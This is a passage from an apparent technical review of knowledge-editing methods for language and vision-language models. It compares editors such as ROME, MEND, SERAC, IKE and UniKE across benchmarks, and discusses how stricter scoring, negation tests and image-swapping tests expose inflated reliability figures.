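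Hase and colleagues' suggested explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. ROME's choice of $v_*$ fits this account, because it searches for a value that produces the new answer after all the later layers have added their part, including any part that still favours the old answer. If this explanation is right, the edit outweighs the old fact without removing it, and traces of the old answer may remain in unedited layers.

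Meng and colleagues had offered part of an answer before Hase and colleagues' paper appeared. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, in which case it shouldn't matter much which of them an editor picks. When they tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, close to where the average trace peaks. This evidence for tracing concerns averages, so it is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, which concerns differences between individual facts.

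Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify the right token and the role of the feed-forward layers, but they dispute its use for choosing which layer to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) first traces facts in Mamba, a model that isn't a transformer, then applies ROME to several sets of weights and reports how well each one works.

For vision-language models, the evidence still comes from averages over many facts. Basu and colleagues found that editing LLaVA's early feed-forward layers worked better than editing its middle or late ones. This is a good reason to edit LLaVA's early layers, but it doesn't show that those layers store the facts, or that tracing a particular fact would help in choosing where to edit it.

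## Experiments that make one edit at a time

In a single-edit experiment, researchers make one edit to the original model, ask the test questions for that edit, and restore the original weights before making the next one. They average the results over hundreds or thousands of edits to score reliability, generality and locality. Most research on editing vision-language models began with this design. ROME needs a typed name to compute its key, so researchers started instead with four text-only methods that they could adapt to inputs combining a photograph and a question.

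### Four editors from text-only research

The simplest method is to fine-tune one layer. The researcher gives the model the photograph and the question, measures how improbable the new answer is, and adjusts the weights of a single layer by gradient descent until that answer becomes likely. In BLIP-2 OPT, Cheng and colleagues trained either the last layer of the language model or the Q-Former, a small transformer that serves as the projector in that model. The procedure doesn't take any other input into account, so it doesn't limit how much the edit changes the model's answers to other inputs.

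MEND starts from the same gradient but transforms it before applying it. For a linear layer with weights $W$, the gradient of the loss on one example is a sum of column-times-row products, one for each token $t$:

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L}=\sum_t \delta_t u_t^\top$$

Here $u_t$ is the layer's input at that token and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at its output. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has 16.8 million entries, but the two vectors for a token have only 8,192 between them. An auxiliary network $g$ can therefore work on the vectors and never needs to handle the matrix:

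$$(\tilde u_t,\tilde\delta_t)=g(u_t,\delta_t),\qquad \Delta W=-\alpha\sum_t\tilde\delta_t\tilde u_t^\top$$

Researchers train $g$ in advance on thousands of practice edits. They penalise it when the edited model fails to give the new answer, and when the model's output on unrelated inputs drifts from the original. For an unrelated input $q$, the edit changes the layer's output by $-\alpha\sum_t\tilde\delta_t(\tilde u_t^\top q)$, so the second penalty favours vectors $\tilde u_t$ that overlap little with ordinary inputs. ROME gets similar protection from the covariance of its keys, whereas MEND learns it from examples. An older method, Knowledge Editor, also trains a network to predict the weight change.

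SERAC leaves the original model untouched and adds a store of edits, a scope classifier and a second model trained to answer in line with an edit. When a question arrives, the classifier compares it with the stored edits. If one matches closely enough, SERAC passes that edit and the question together to the second model. Otherwise the original model answers. Locality therefore depends almost entirely on the classifier. Huang and colleagues built their classifier from BERT, which reads text but not images.

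IKE, short for in-context knowledge editing, changes no weights either. It puts the new fact in the prompt, along with demonstrations. Some demonstrations repeat a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show an unrelated question that keeps its old answer. A retriever picks them from a training set by their similarity to the new fact and places the most similar ones last, closest to the question.

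### Correcting a model's mistakes

Cheng and colleagues tested these methods in 2023 on MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing vision-language models. They built it from questions and image captions that models had got wrong. Its test set has 2,093 question-answering edits and 1,000 captioning edits. They edited BLIP-2 OPT, with 3.8 billion parameters, and MiniGPT-4, with 7.3 billion. Both models are now old, but later papers kept using them for comparison.

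On the question-answering edits to BLIP-2, MEND reached 99.4% reliability and left 96.7% of answers about unrelated images unchanged. SERAC and IKE also reached almost 100% reliability, but they left only 2.9% and 2.5% of those answers unchanged. On MiniGPT-4, the shares left unchanged were 81.1% for MEND, 5.5% for SERAC, and 3.7% for IKE. SERAC preserved nearly all answers to unrelated text-only questions, and IKE preserved about half. Cheng and colleagues attribute the contrast between image and text questions to SERAC's training, which constrained it to preserve answers to unrelated text questions but not unrelated image questions, and to IKE's lack of a strong constraint on either.

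Fine-tuning did badly. Training the last layer of BLIP-2's language model gave 58.0% reliability and 3.1% image locality. In MiniGPT-4, the same approach scored 70.1% when Cheng and colleagues counted correct tokens, which is how most scores in this literature are calculated, and 0.1% when they required the whole answer to match.

Cheng and colleagues also compared edits to different parts of the model. MEND's reliability on BLIP-2 was 99.4% when it edited the language part and 65.2% when it edited the vision part. They suggest that a change to the last language layer acts directly on the output, while a change to the vision part only alters the language model's input. This makes the language part easy to edit, but a model that used to call a barrier a ladder can learn to produce the word "barrier" without any change in how it represents the object.

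Every edit in MMEdit corrects a mistake, so the benchmark can't measure how strongly a model retains a fact that it learned correctly from many documents but that later changed.

### Editors designed for images and text

These results left a clear gap: the methods that generalised best to new pictures also changed the answers to unrelated ones. UniKE, the method that Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, introduced, tries to close it by making two kinds of edit inside the same layers. The first adds entries to the feed-forward memory. If $q$ is the input to a feed-forward network, the edited network computes

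$$\text{FFN}_{\text{edit}}(q)=\text{FFN}(q)+\text{Act}(qK_{\text{new}}+b_{\text{new}})\,V_{\text{new}}$$

where $K_{\text{new}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ hold the added keys and values. The original entries stay as they are.

The second edit imitates a prompt full of demonstrations without lengthening the prompt. When demonstrations precede a question, the attention output for the question's tokens is a weighted average of two parts:

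$$h=(1-w)\,h_{\text{input}}+w\,h_{\text{know}}$$

The vector $h_{\text{input}}$ is what attention would return without the demonstrations, $h_{\text{know}}$ is what it draws from them, and $w$ is the demonstrations' share of the attention. In IKE, the model's own attention determines $w$. UniKE stores hidden states from worked examples, retrieves the 40 most similar ones in each of the last four layers, and sets $w$ by their similarity to the current question, so a question unlike the stored examples should receive little of $h_{\text{know}}$. The formula printed in the paper instead weights $h_{\text{input}}$ by the similarity, which would have the opposite effect, but the paper's explanation and its tests with fixed weights match the version given here. UniKE also takes the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers as a direction towards truthful answers, and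 adds it to the new values so that they fit the single edited example less closely.

Removing parts of UniKE shows which of them matter. On question-answering edits to MiniGPT-4, the added entries alone gave 67.4% image generality and 83.1% image locality, while the retrieved states alone gave 93.3% generality but only 30.5% locality. Combining the added entries with ordinary IKE gave only 71.8% and 50.1%, but using both edits inside the same layers gave 89.6% and 85.3%. The remaining refinements raised these to 92.8% and 88.8%. MEND scored 82.2% and 81.1% in the same comparison.

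Other designs find the layers that process the image and edit there. VisEdit, from *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (2024), measures how much different layers contribute to the answer. It then uses an adapter, a small trained module, to insert the edit into the visual representations at the layers that contribute most.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, argue that this neglects the text. They added noise to the image tokens or the text tokens of LLaVA-1.5 at different layers and found that the two kinds of token were sensitive at different layers. They then edited one kind at a time, at layers 16 to 19. Edits to text tokens reached about 97.8% reliability but changed 8–15% of answers to unrelated text questions. Edits to image tokens reached about 96% and changed none of those answers, as expected, since text questions have no image tokens to edit. Both kinds of edit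 changed at least a fifth of answers to unrelated image questions.

Shi and colleagues edited image tokens with high reliability, which qualifies Cheng and colleagues' finding that the vision side is hard to edit. The two studies used different models and methods, and Shi and colleagues edited the image tokens after these had entered the language model. An editor can evidently change an answer through the visual representations if it acts at a suitable point.

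DualEdit edits text tokens at layer 16 and image tokens at layer 19, and a gate switches both adapters on or off. The gate compares the hidden state $h^i$ of the current input's last token with the stored state $h^e$ of the edited example:

$$\text{Sim}=\frac{h^e\cdot h^i}{\|h^e\|\,\|h^i\|}$$

If the similarity is below a threshold, the original model answers. This is the same idea as SERAC's scope classifier, except that the last token's state already combines the question with the picture, so the gate has some information about both. Shi and colleagues found that this state separated reworded versions of an edit from unrelated inputs, while the other image and text representations did not. However, the unrelated inputs in MMEdit come from other datasets, and the hard case for a gate is the same question about a similar-looking person.

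Comparing editors across papers is risky, because the same baselines get very different scores. The table gives reliability followed by image locality, in percent, for question-answering edits to BLIP-2 OPT on MMEdit.

| Editor | Cheng and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the language part | 58.0 / 3.1 | 58.7 / 63.1 | 24.9 / 89.6 |
| MEND | 99.4 / 96.7 | 99.4 / 96.6 | 92.6 / 65.2 |
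| SERAC | 100.0 / 2.9 | 99.4 / 2.9 | 91.2 / 0.3 |
| IKE | 100.0 / 2.5 | 99.7 / 2.5 | 100.0 / 1.9 |

Gentler fine-tuning might explain why Shi and colleagues report lower reliability and higher locality for that baseline, but it doesn't obviously explain how Pan and colleagues got nearly the same reliability as Cheng and colleagues with twenty times the image locality. MEND's image locality also differs between papers by more than 30 points, which is more than most new editors claim to improve on it. The only result all three papers share is that SERAC and IKE do poorly on unrelated images.

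### Real photographs and dependent questions

Huang and colleagues used real photographs for the second images in VLKEB's 3,174 test edits because MMEdit's generated pictures may not show what the originals did. MEND's image generality on BLIP-2 was 79.1% on MMEdit, in Pan and colleagues' results, and 98.5% on VLKEB. The generated pictures may explain part of the apparent failure to generalise across images, although the edits also differ between the two benchmarks.

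These are the VLKEB scores for LLaVA-1.5, in percent, with image locality measured on similar-looking entities:

| Editor | Reliability | Text locality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language part | 99.6 | 86.3 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Fine-tuning, vision part | 99.8 | 100.0 | 18.8 | 54.4 |
| Knowledge Editor | 99.1 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 48.6 |
| MEND | 99.5 | 99.4 | 90.1 | 40.4 |
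| SERAC | 99.9 | 100.0 | 1.9 | 45.0 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 68.7 | 14.3 | 63.3 |

Reliability no longer distinguishes the methods. SERAC's locality depends heavily on the choice of test question. Its classifier easily recognises trivia questions as unrelated, but it sends nearly all the image questions to the second model because they are worded much like the edited ones.

Most of the editors fail on portability. Before any edit, the five models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 36.8% on these dependent questions, because a model can get some tokens of an answer right from the wording alone. The reported scores average 35.9% after an edit with MEND, no better than with no edit, and 26.7% after fine-tuning the language part. An edit with MEND makes a model call the man in the photograph Ronaldo but doesn't help it answer where he plays, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the edited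 model keeps answering as if he were the original person. IKE averages 56.9%, probably because the model can reason from the name in the prompt. Scores fell for nearly every model and method as the questions required more steps, up to four.

Huang and colleagues then edited the linked fact as well, so that the model learned both that the man is Ronaldo and where Ronaldo plays. Portability rose for every combination of model and editor they tried. With fine-tuning of the language part, it went from 30.2% to 74.8% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 16.2% to 88.9% in Qwen-VL. But when they examined what SERAC had retrieved, they found that it often supplied only the second fact, which contains the answer. They call this a "cheat sheet". The fine-tuned models may also have learned the second answer directly, without connecting it to the photograph. In practice, someone updating a real model has to list the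 consequences of a change and edit those too.

### Neighbouring questions

Most questions in both benchmarks are about recognising an object. In *ComprehendEdit*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort the questions by type and found 4,854 such questions out of 8,439 in MMEdit, and 8,089 out of 8,164 in an earlier version of VLKEB. MMEdit has only 16 questions about spatial relations and 8 about reading text in an image. The ComprehendEdit benchmark has 17,932 questions across eight tasks, including counting, reading text, spatial relations and numerical reasoning from charts.

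Ma and colleagues also test each edit with other questions from its own dataset. Unrelated questions normally come from a different dataset, which makes them easy to tell apart from the edit. The generalisation index is the share of questions that the model used to get wrong and now gets right. The preservation index is the share that it used to get right and still does. To limit the number of tests, they use only the four nearest and four farthest neighbours of each edit, measuring distance once by image and once by question.

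Every editor scored low on both indices, with at most 16% for BLIP-2 and 25% for MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's questions, and at most 40% on ComprehendEdit. An unedited model would score 0% for generalisation and 100% for preservation. A single correction therefore turned most of the correct neighbouring answers wrong, even with editors that look safe on questions from elsewhere.

The generalisation index is harder to interpret, and for replaced facts the preservation index is the one that matters. If someone corrects a model that called a parrot an eagle, better answers about other birds would be welcome. But there is no reason to expect that updating which post a minister holds will fix the model's other mistakes, which are outside the edit scope.

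Ma and colleagues' own editor, HICE, adds a filter to IKE. A classifier decides from the wording whether a question belongs to the edited domain. If it does, HICE adds 16 similar demonstrations to the prompt; otherwise, the original model answers. In MiniGPT-4, improving the classifier and giving it a memory of difficult questions from outside the domain raised locality on unrelated images from 36.0% to 81.6%. Reliability fell from 95.6% to 93.2% because the filter now rejected some questions it should have let through. Since the filter reads only the question, it cannot distinguish two photographs that come with the same wording.

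### Gestures, signs and clinical findings

MMKE-Bench (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is one of two benchmarks that come close to testing edits to rules with images. It edits three kinds of knowledge: facts about entities, the meanings of visual signals such as referee gestures and traffic signs, and personal facts about a user. The personal facts are new to the model, while the other two kinds are invented replacements. One example replaces the picture of the offside signal in football with that of the substitution signal, and moves the free kick from the place of the offence to the penalty spot.

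MMKE-Bench's edits are descriptions in ordinary prose, and its reliability questions ask about one detail. The model therefore has to extract the answer from what it learned, whereas MMEdit and VLKEB only required repeating it. Scores fell accordingly. Fine-tuning the language part of LLaVA-1.5 reached 99.6% reliability on VLKEB but 49.5% on image questions about MMKE-Bench's entities. IKE, usually the best method for reproducing the new content, averaged 61.5% on image questions with the same model.

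On this benchmark, SERAC preserved over 99% of answers about unrelated images in LLaVA-1.5, although Du and colleagues took those questions from VLKEB, where it had preserved 2%. The likely reason is that its classifier passed almost no questions to the second model, so SERAC hardly changed any answers. Its text reliability for entities in MiniGPT-4 was 31.88%, about what an unedited model would score. Fine-tuning only the projector, which can't affect questions without an image, scored 31.89%.

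Du and colleagues conclude that visual meanings are harder to edit than entities, but the evidence is weaker than the headline scores suggest. In MiniGPT-4, IKE scored 54.9% on image questions about edited meanings and 53.8% on those about entities, and fine-tuning the language part also did slightly better on meanings. Scores on text questions were lower for meanings than for entities, but the unedited model also scored lower on meanings, at 24.9% compared with 31.9%. IKE raised these text scores by 30.5 points for meanings and 24.5 for entities.

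The clear difference is in portability, where MiniGPT-4's best score was 14.7% on meanings and 41.6% on entities, both with Knowledge Editor. But the two sets of questions differ. For an entity, the model answers a question that needs a second fact. For a gesture, it sees two pictures side by side and has to say, for instance, what colour top the referee giving the offside signal is wearing. This tests whether the model can find the newly assigned gesture rather than whether it can work out what the changed rule means for play.

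Testing an edited gesture on new pictures gives more direct evidence about rules, because a rule has to hold for every instance of a sign. Most editing methods scored only slightly lower when the picture changed. The exception was fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5's projector, which scored 51.4% on the edited picture and 40.7% on another picture of the same thing. This suggests that the model had partly memorised the image. For entities, the same method scored no lower on new pictures.

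Only 293 of the test edits concern visual meanings, and few of these are strictly rules, because they include textures, colours and art styles as well as signs and gestures. The locality questions don't cover neighbouring rules, where damage seems most likely. For example, after an edit to the offside signal, no question tests whether the model still understands the signal for a corner kick.

In *MultiMedEdit*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested editing on 2,751 clinical questions. Some are about findings in medical images, and others require reasoning across several views or across images taken at different times. They edited the language part of two general models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, and one medical model, HuatuoGPT. They compared LoRA, instructions in the prompt, and two memory-based methods, GRACE and WISE. GRACE stores each edit as an entry that replaces a hidden state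 when a similar input arrives, while WISE writes edits to a separate addressable memory.

GRACE failed most strikingly on reworded questions. On reasoning questions in Qwen2-VL, it gave the corrected answer 99.6% of the time with the original wording but 7.0% of the time after rewording. Its locality was perfect because its edits affected almost nothing beyond the original wording. LoRA's results depended on the model. On questions about findings, its reliability was about 90% in HuatuoGPT, with 88.7% on reworded questions, but only 18.5% in Qwen2-VL. Prompting required the fewest resources to run but was the most likely to alter unrelated answers, changing about a fifth of them on text questions in Qwen2-VL.

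Wen and colleagues' edits are also corrections. They kept questions that another medical model had answered wrongly, and each edit installs the right answer to one of them. In one example, WISE edits LLaVA-OneVision to link an enlarged liver of uniform density on a scan to metabolic disorders. The benchmark then rewords the question but keeps the same scans. It doesn't include a different patient with the same finding, or a patient with a similar scan to whom the rule doesn't apply.

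For images, there is some evidence that an editor can attach a new meaning to a sign and that the meaning carries over to other pictures of it. There is very little evidence about whether a model applies a changed rule correctly. There is reason to doubt it, because in the text-only experiments on formulas and clinical guidelines described earlier, models often learned or recognised a new rule without fully applying it.

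### What resetting the model hides

Restoring the model after every edit isolates each edit's effect, but also makes the task easier than real updating. As Huang and colleagues point out, a memory method that holds a single edit has only one thing to retrieve. Its classifier can still misjudge whether to use that edit, but it doesn't have to choose among several. For methods that change weights, the reset prevents damage from accumulating. MEND, the safest editor on VLKEB, breaks down after about 14 successive edits to MiniGPT-4.

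IKE has a different advantage because the experimenter puts the relevant fact before every test question. The score therefore measures how well a model uses a fact that somebody has already found for it. For this reason, Huang and colleagues left IKE out of their tests with many edits.

The trained editors also learn from a collection of similar edits, which may not exist when a minister changes office or an authority revises a guideline. VLKEB supplies 5,000 training edits of the same form as the test edits, and MMEdit supplies 6,346 for question answering. MEND and SERAC learn from these what a typical edit and a typical unrelated question look like. None of these experiments measures how well an editor trained on one kind of change handles another.

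These benchmarks also don't contain facts that changed in the world. Their edits correct mistakes, install invented answers or add personal facts. The invented offside rule, for example, has no date on which it replaced the old one. The scoring therefore doesn't include questions about what used to be true, and an editing method could get full marks even if it erased the model's knowledge of the old facts.

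## Stricter tests of edits that seemed to work

Many editors reach almost 100% reliability in single-edit experiments. That score usually requires the model to answer only the exact question used for the edit, with the scorer supplying the correct beginning of the answer. Several groups have since repeated such experiments with harder questions or less help. Most tested text-only models, but their results also bear on edits that involve images, because the vision-language experiments borrowed many of their editors and much of their scoring from text-only research.

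### Letting the model write its own answer

Teacher forcing is a training technique that editing researchers adopted for testing. Let $x$ be the question and let the target answer consist of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$. At each position, the scorer gives the model the question and the correct earlier tokens, then checks whether the model's most likely next token is the right one:

$$S_{\text{forced}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{w}\,p(w\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=y_t\Big\}$$

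In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, whether they are right or wrong:

$$\hat y_t=\arg\max_w\,p(w\mid x,\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1})$$

Real users always get free generation, since nobody has the correct answer to feed in.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scoring method affects results in text-only models. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. Under stricter scoring, six editing methods succeeded on average 38.5% of the time in Llama-2-7b-chat, ranging from 61.1% for fine-tuning to 1.2% for GRACE. Under the usual scoring, the average was about 96%.

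Harder questions explain little of this gap. When Yang and colleagues changed only the scoring of two older benchmarks, average success across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

The usual test gives the model only the question from the edit, applies teacher forcing, and cuts the output at the length of the target answer. The score is the share of matching tokens, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. The stricter test puts task instructions before the question and lets the model write freely until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break. Another language model then judges the whole answer right or wrong.

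For the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which is three tokens if each name counts as one. Under the usual scoring, the model predicts "Wilhelm" from the question, "Conrad" from the question plus "Wilhelm", and "Röntgen" from the question plus "Wilhelm Conrad". Scoring ends there, with three out of three correct. When an edited model wrote freely, it produced the full name and then repeated it twice, and the judge has to assess all of that text.

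After a worse edit, the model's first word might be "Albert". Teacher forcing marks that word wrong but replaces it with "Wilhelm", so the model may well complete the rest of the name and score two out of three. In free generation, "Albert" stays, so the model probably continues with "Einstein" and scores zero.

Yang and colleagues changed these features in controlled tests of Llama-3-8b on 3,000 questions. The table below combines their results, with each row adding one change to the row above. The figures are reliability in percent.

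| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut at the target's length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

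GRACE loses most of its success when other text precedes the question, consistent with its poor results on reworded clinical questions. The other four methods lose the most when the model can write past the target's length. The paper also cites teacher forcing as a cause, but its effect depends on the prompt. When the prompt was only the question, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score by 1.8 points and didn't change fine-tuning's.

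Some of these losses occur because the model fails to stop after the answer, rather than because it failed to learn the fact. A reader who sees Röntgen's name three times still learns who won the prize. But other continuations are misleading. In an answer about April Fools' Day, an edited model wrote the target, "April 1st", and then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

The judge may also introduce errors. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, note that target answers usually have fewer than five tokens, while evaluations often allow outputs of up to 512, and argue that this mismatch in length biases the judge. They scored the same edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three ways. AlphaEdit reached 96.2% with teacher forcing, 78.0% when the freely written answer had to match exactly, and 84.4% with a judge. For RLEdit, which trains a network to compute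 the weight changes, the scores were 93.6%, 72.5% and 58.9%. The judge scored AlphaEdit higher than exact matching did and RLEdit lower, but both editors scored highest with teacher forcing. Even the unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing, although it wrote the exact answer only 18.1% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then made the models choose between the old answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. Edited models chose the new answer much less often than their usual scores would suggest. In one example, a model wrote "DC Universe" as the edit required but chose its original answer, "New Gods", from the list. The researchers conclude that the edits changed what the models wrote without overwriting what they had stored. Alternatively, the edits may have made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in general. Either way, a user who asks an edited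 model to compare two answers may get the outdated one.

Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits in succession, and average success fell to 9.3%. Fine-tuning still reached 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%, based on their figures. But fine-tuning had low locality under the stricter scoring, between 0.4% and 20.4% depending on the model.

No comparable test covers the main vision-language editors, but their scores show signs of the same inflation. For instance, when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, it scored well when graded on matching tokens but close to zero when graded on matching whole answers. Reliability scores near 100% on image benchmarks that use teacher forcing are therefore better read as upper limits.

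### Negation and true-or-false questions

An edited model can write the new answer fluently and still use it in the wrong statements. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with nine editors from the ROME and MEMIT family and applied 2,000 edits to each of two text-only models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They made each edit with either the normal sentence or its negation ("is not English"), then tested the model with either "is" or "is not".

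The table shows how often Llama-3 produced the edit's target, such as "English", after being edited with MEMIT. High scores are good in the first and third columns, where the edit and the test agree, but not in the other two, where the target contradicts the edit.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
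| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets doesn't fit the last row. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama-3 gave the target after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases, whichever editor the researchers used. MEMIT still made the new answer more probable than the old one after "is not" in 80.3% of cases, but usually not probable enough for the model to write it.

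These tables have no row for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from editing. Language models can have trouble with negation even without editing. *How Language Models Process Negation (2026)* gave each negated prompt several acceptable answers and averaged over them, because this greatly raised the measured accuracy. An unedited model might also complete "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not" with "French".

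In the second test, which avoids negation, the model judges whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3 wrote the new answer in 98.2% of cases but called the matching statement true in only 64.6%. For Qwen2.5, the scores were 93.4% and 37.3%. The true-or-false score was lower than the written-answer score in 67 of the 72 combinations of editor, dataset and model. In one large exception, Qwen2.5 edited with EMMET on MQuAKE scored 38.2% on written answers and 74.1% on true-or-false judgments. Every statement in this test is true after the edit, so a model that called everything true would score 100%. Including matching false statements would have prevented this.

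Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to the aim of changing a model as little as possible. They compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a few meaningless changes to the pixels make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. An editor also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective does not penalise that output where it would be wrong. The smallest such change may be to link "Darrieux" directly to "English" and skip the relation between them.

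There is other evidence for such a shortcut. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit one fact about a subject, then asked about a different fact about the same subject. In three models, the edited answer beat the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, as if the model answered "English" when asked for Darrieux's profession. When they kept the relation and changed the subject, this happened in 18% to 21% of cases.

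The evidence that minimal change causes the shortcut is weaker. Liu and colleagues did not compare small changes with large ones, and the failure may instead come from where all nine editors act, which is at the end of the subject's name, before "is" or "is not". Later layers can still use the word "not" to suppress the answer, as they apparently did in most of the Wiki-CounterFact cases. The same editor, with the same objective, gave the forbidden answer 69% of the time on one dataset and 6% on another, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. The evidence better supports the conclusion that an objective made only of positive examples does not constrain the answers to related negative questions.

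### Whether the image still counts

Another possible shortcut for a vision-language model is to connect the new answer to the wording of the question and ignore the picture. Standard image locality tests don't reveal this, because the unrelated pictures usually come with unrelated questions. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces De-VQA, a test that swaps the pictures and questions around.

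For each edit, De-VQA takes four questions: the edited one, a similar one, an unrelated question about an image, and a question that needs no image. It pairs each with the picture used in the edit, the picture that came with the similar question, an unrelated picture, and no picture at all. One of the 16 combinations is the edit itself, and two are the standard locality tests. Han and colleagues use seven of the remaining 13. Suppose an edit teaches the model that a boy in a photograph is wearing black shoes. In one combination, the model is given the same question with a photograph of a boy in yellow shoes, and in another it is given the question with no photograph.

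The next table shows results for MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's questions. Each cell gives the share of cases in which the model did not repeat the new answer, first for MEND and then for MEND with the repair described below.

| Question | Edited image | Similar image | Unrelated image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question | (the edit) | 1.0 → 52.0 | 3.0 → 62.0 | 8.5 → 76.0 |
| Similar question | 2.5 → 64.5 | 82.8 → 81.4 | not used | 23.0 → 88.0 |

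With MEND alone, the model repeated the new answer for 99% of similar pictures and 97% of unrelated ones. Yet in the same experiment, MEND scored 88.7% on standard image locality and 99.5% on image generality. De-VQA also casts doubt on earlier generality scores, because an edit that makes the model ignore the picture gets a perfect score whenever the test shows another picture of the same thing.

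Han and colleagues call this failure transient blindness. They traced which tokens contributed most to the output and found that image tokens contributed less after a MEND edit, particularly in the last layers, where they had made the edit. They also found that, on reworded versions of the edited questions, the edit shifted MiniGPT-4's outputs at image tokens only 4% as much as at text tokens.

Their repair adds a term to the loss that MEND uses when it trains its auxiliary network. If $p_\theta$ is the original model's output distribution and $p_{\theta'}$ the edited model's, the new term is

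$$\mathcal{L}^{M}_{\text{loc}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The inputs $x$ are the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question with no picture, and a similar question with its own picture. The network therefore learns to produce the new answer for the edited picture and to keep its original output when the picture changes. Locality improved by 17% on average across models and datasets.

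Three of the tested combinations match the kinds used in training, so improvement there is expected. But the other combinations in the table improved too, including the edited question with a similar picture. After the repair, MiniGPT-4 still repeated the new answer for 48% of similar pictures, and BLIP-2 for 75%. In most of the paper's tables, MiniGPT-4's standard image locality also fell from 88.7% to 69.0% after the repair, although one lists the score after repair as 89.0%.

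Another weakness is that De-VQA's scoring counts any output other than the new answer as a success, even nonsense. The test can therefore show that the new answer has spread too far, but a good score doesn't show that the model kept its original answer.

On VLKEB, after a MEND edit, MiniGPT-4 repeated the new answer for almost 95% of unrelated pictures but never when there was no picture. This doesn't fit the explanation that the model simply follows the text. The edit seems to take effect when the question comes with an image, largely regardless of what the image shows.

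An edited model can also use the picture but rely on the wrong part of it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pictures of birds in which the background varies independently of the bird's habitat label. If an edit about a water bird stops working when the same bird appears in front of a forest, the model has tied the new answer to the water in the background. This would matter for edits about a minister whose photographs all show the same podium, or about a road sign that appears on only one street in the editing examples.

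### Following an edit to its consequences

Updating one fact often requires other answers to change too, which researchers call ripple effects. Multi-hop questions test for these effects by chaining facts together. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, the edit installs $(s_1,r_1,o_1^*)$, the model already stores $(o_1^*,r_2,o_2^*)$, and the question combines $s_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$. For example, if an edit changes the country of Ilse Marrow, an invented diplomat, to Brazil, a model that already stores Brazil's capital should answer "Brasília" when asked for the capital of her country.

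Researchers working on text-only models have run such tests since 2023. MQuAKE, a benchmark from that year, showed that editing methods that passed direct questions often failed multi-hop ones. A study led by Roi Cohen the same year reached a similar conclusion about the ripple effects of an edit. The low portability scores on VLKEB and MMKE-Bench fit the same pattern.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, partly explain why ROME fails on these questions. A model that answers in one pass has to find "Brazil" first and look up its capital in later layers. If the edit is in a late layer, "Brazil" appears only after the layers that could have looked up the capital. Edits in later layers also generalised much worse to other wordings. In a third failure, the model gave the edited fact as its final answer, such as "Brazil"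 when asked for the capital.

Ye and colleagues argue that we can't expect editors to solve this problem through the edit alone. The training text for an edit describes Marrow's new post but not where she works. Many sets of weights fit that text perfectly but give different answers about her workplace. The set an editor arrives at depends on its design, such as which layer it changes, and on chance details of the optimisation.

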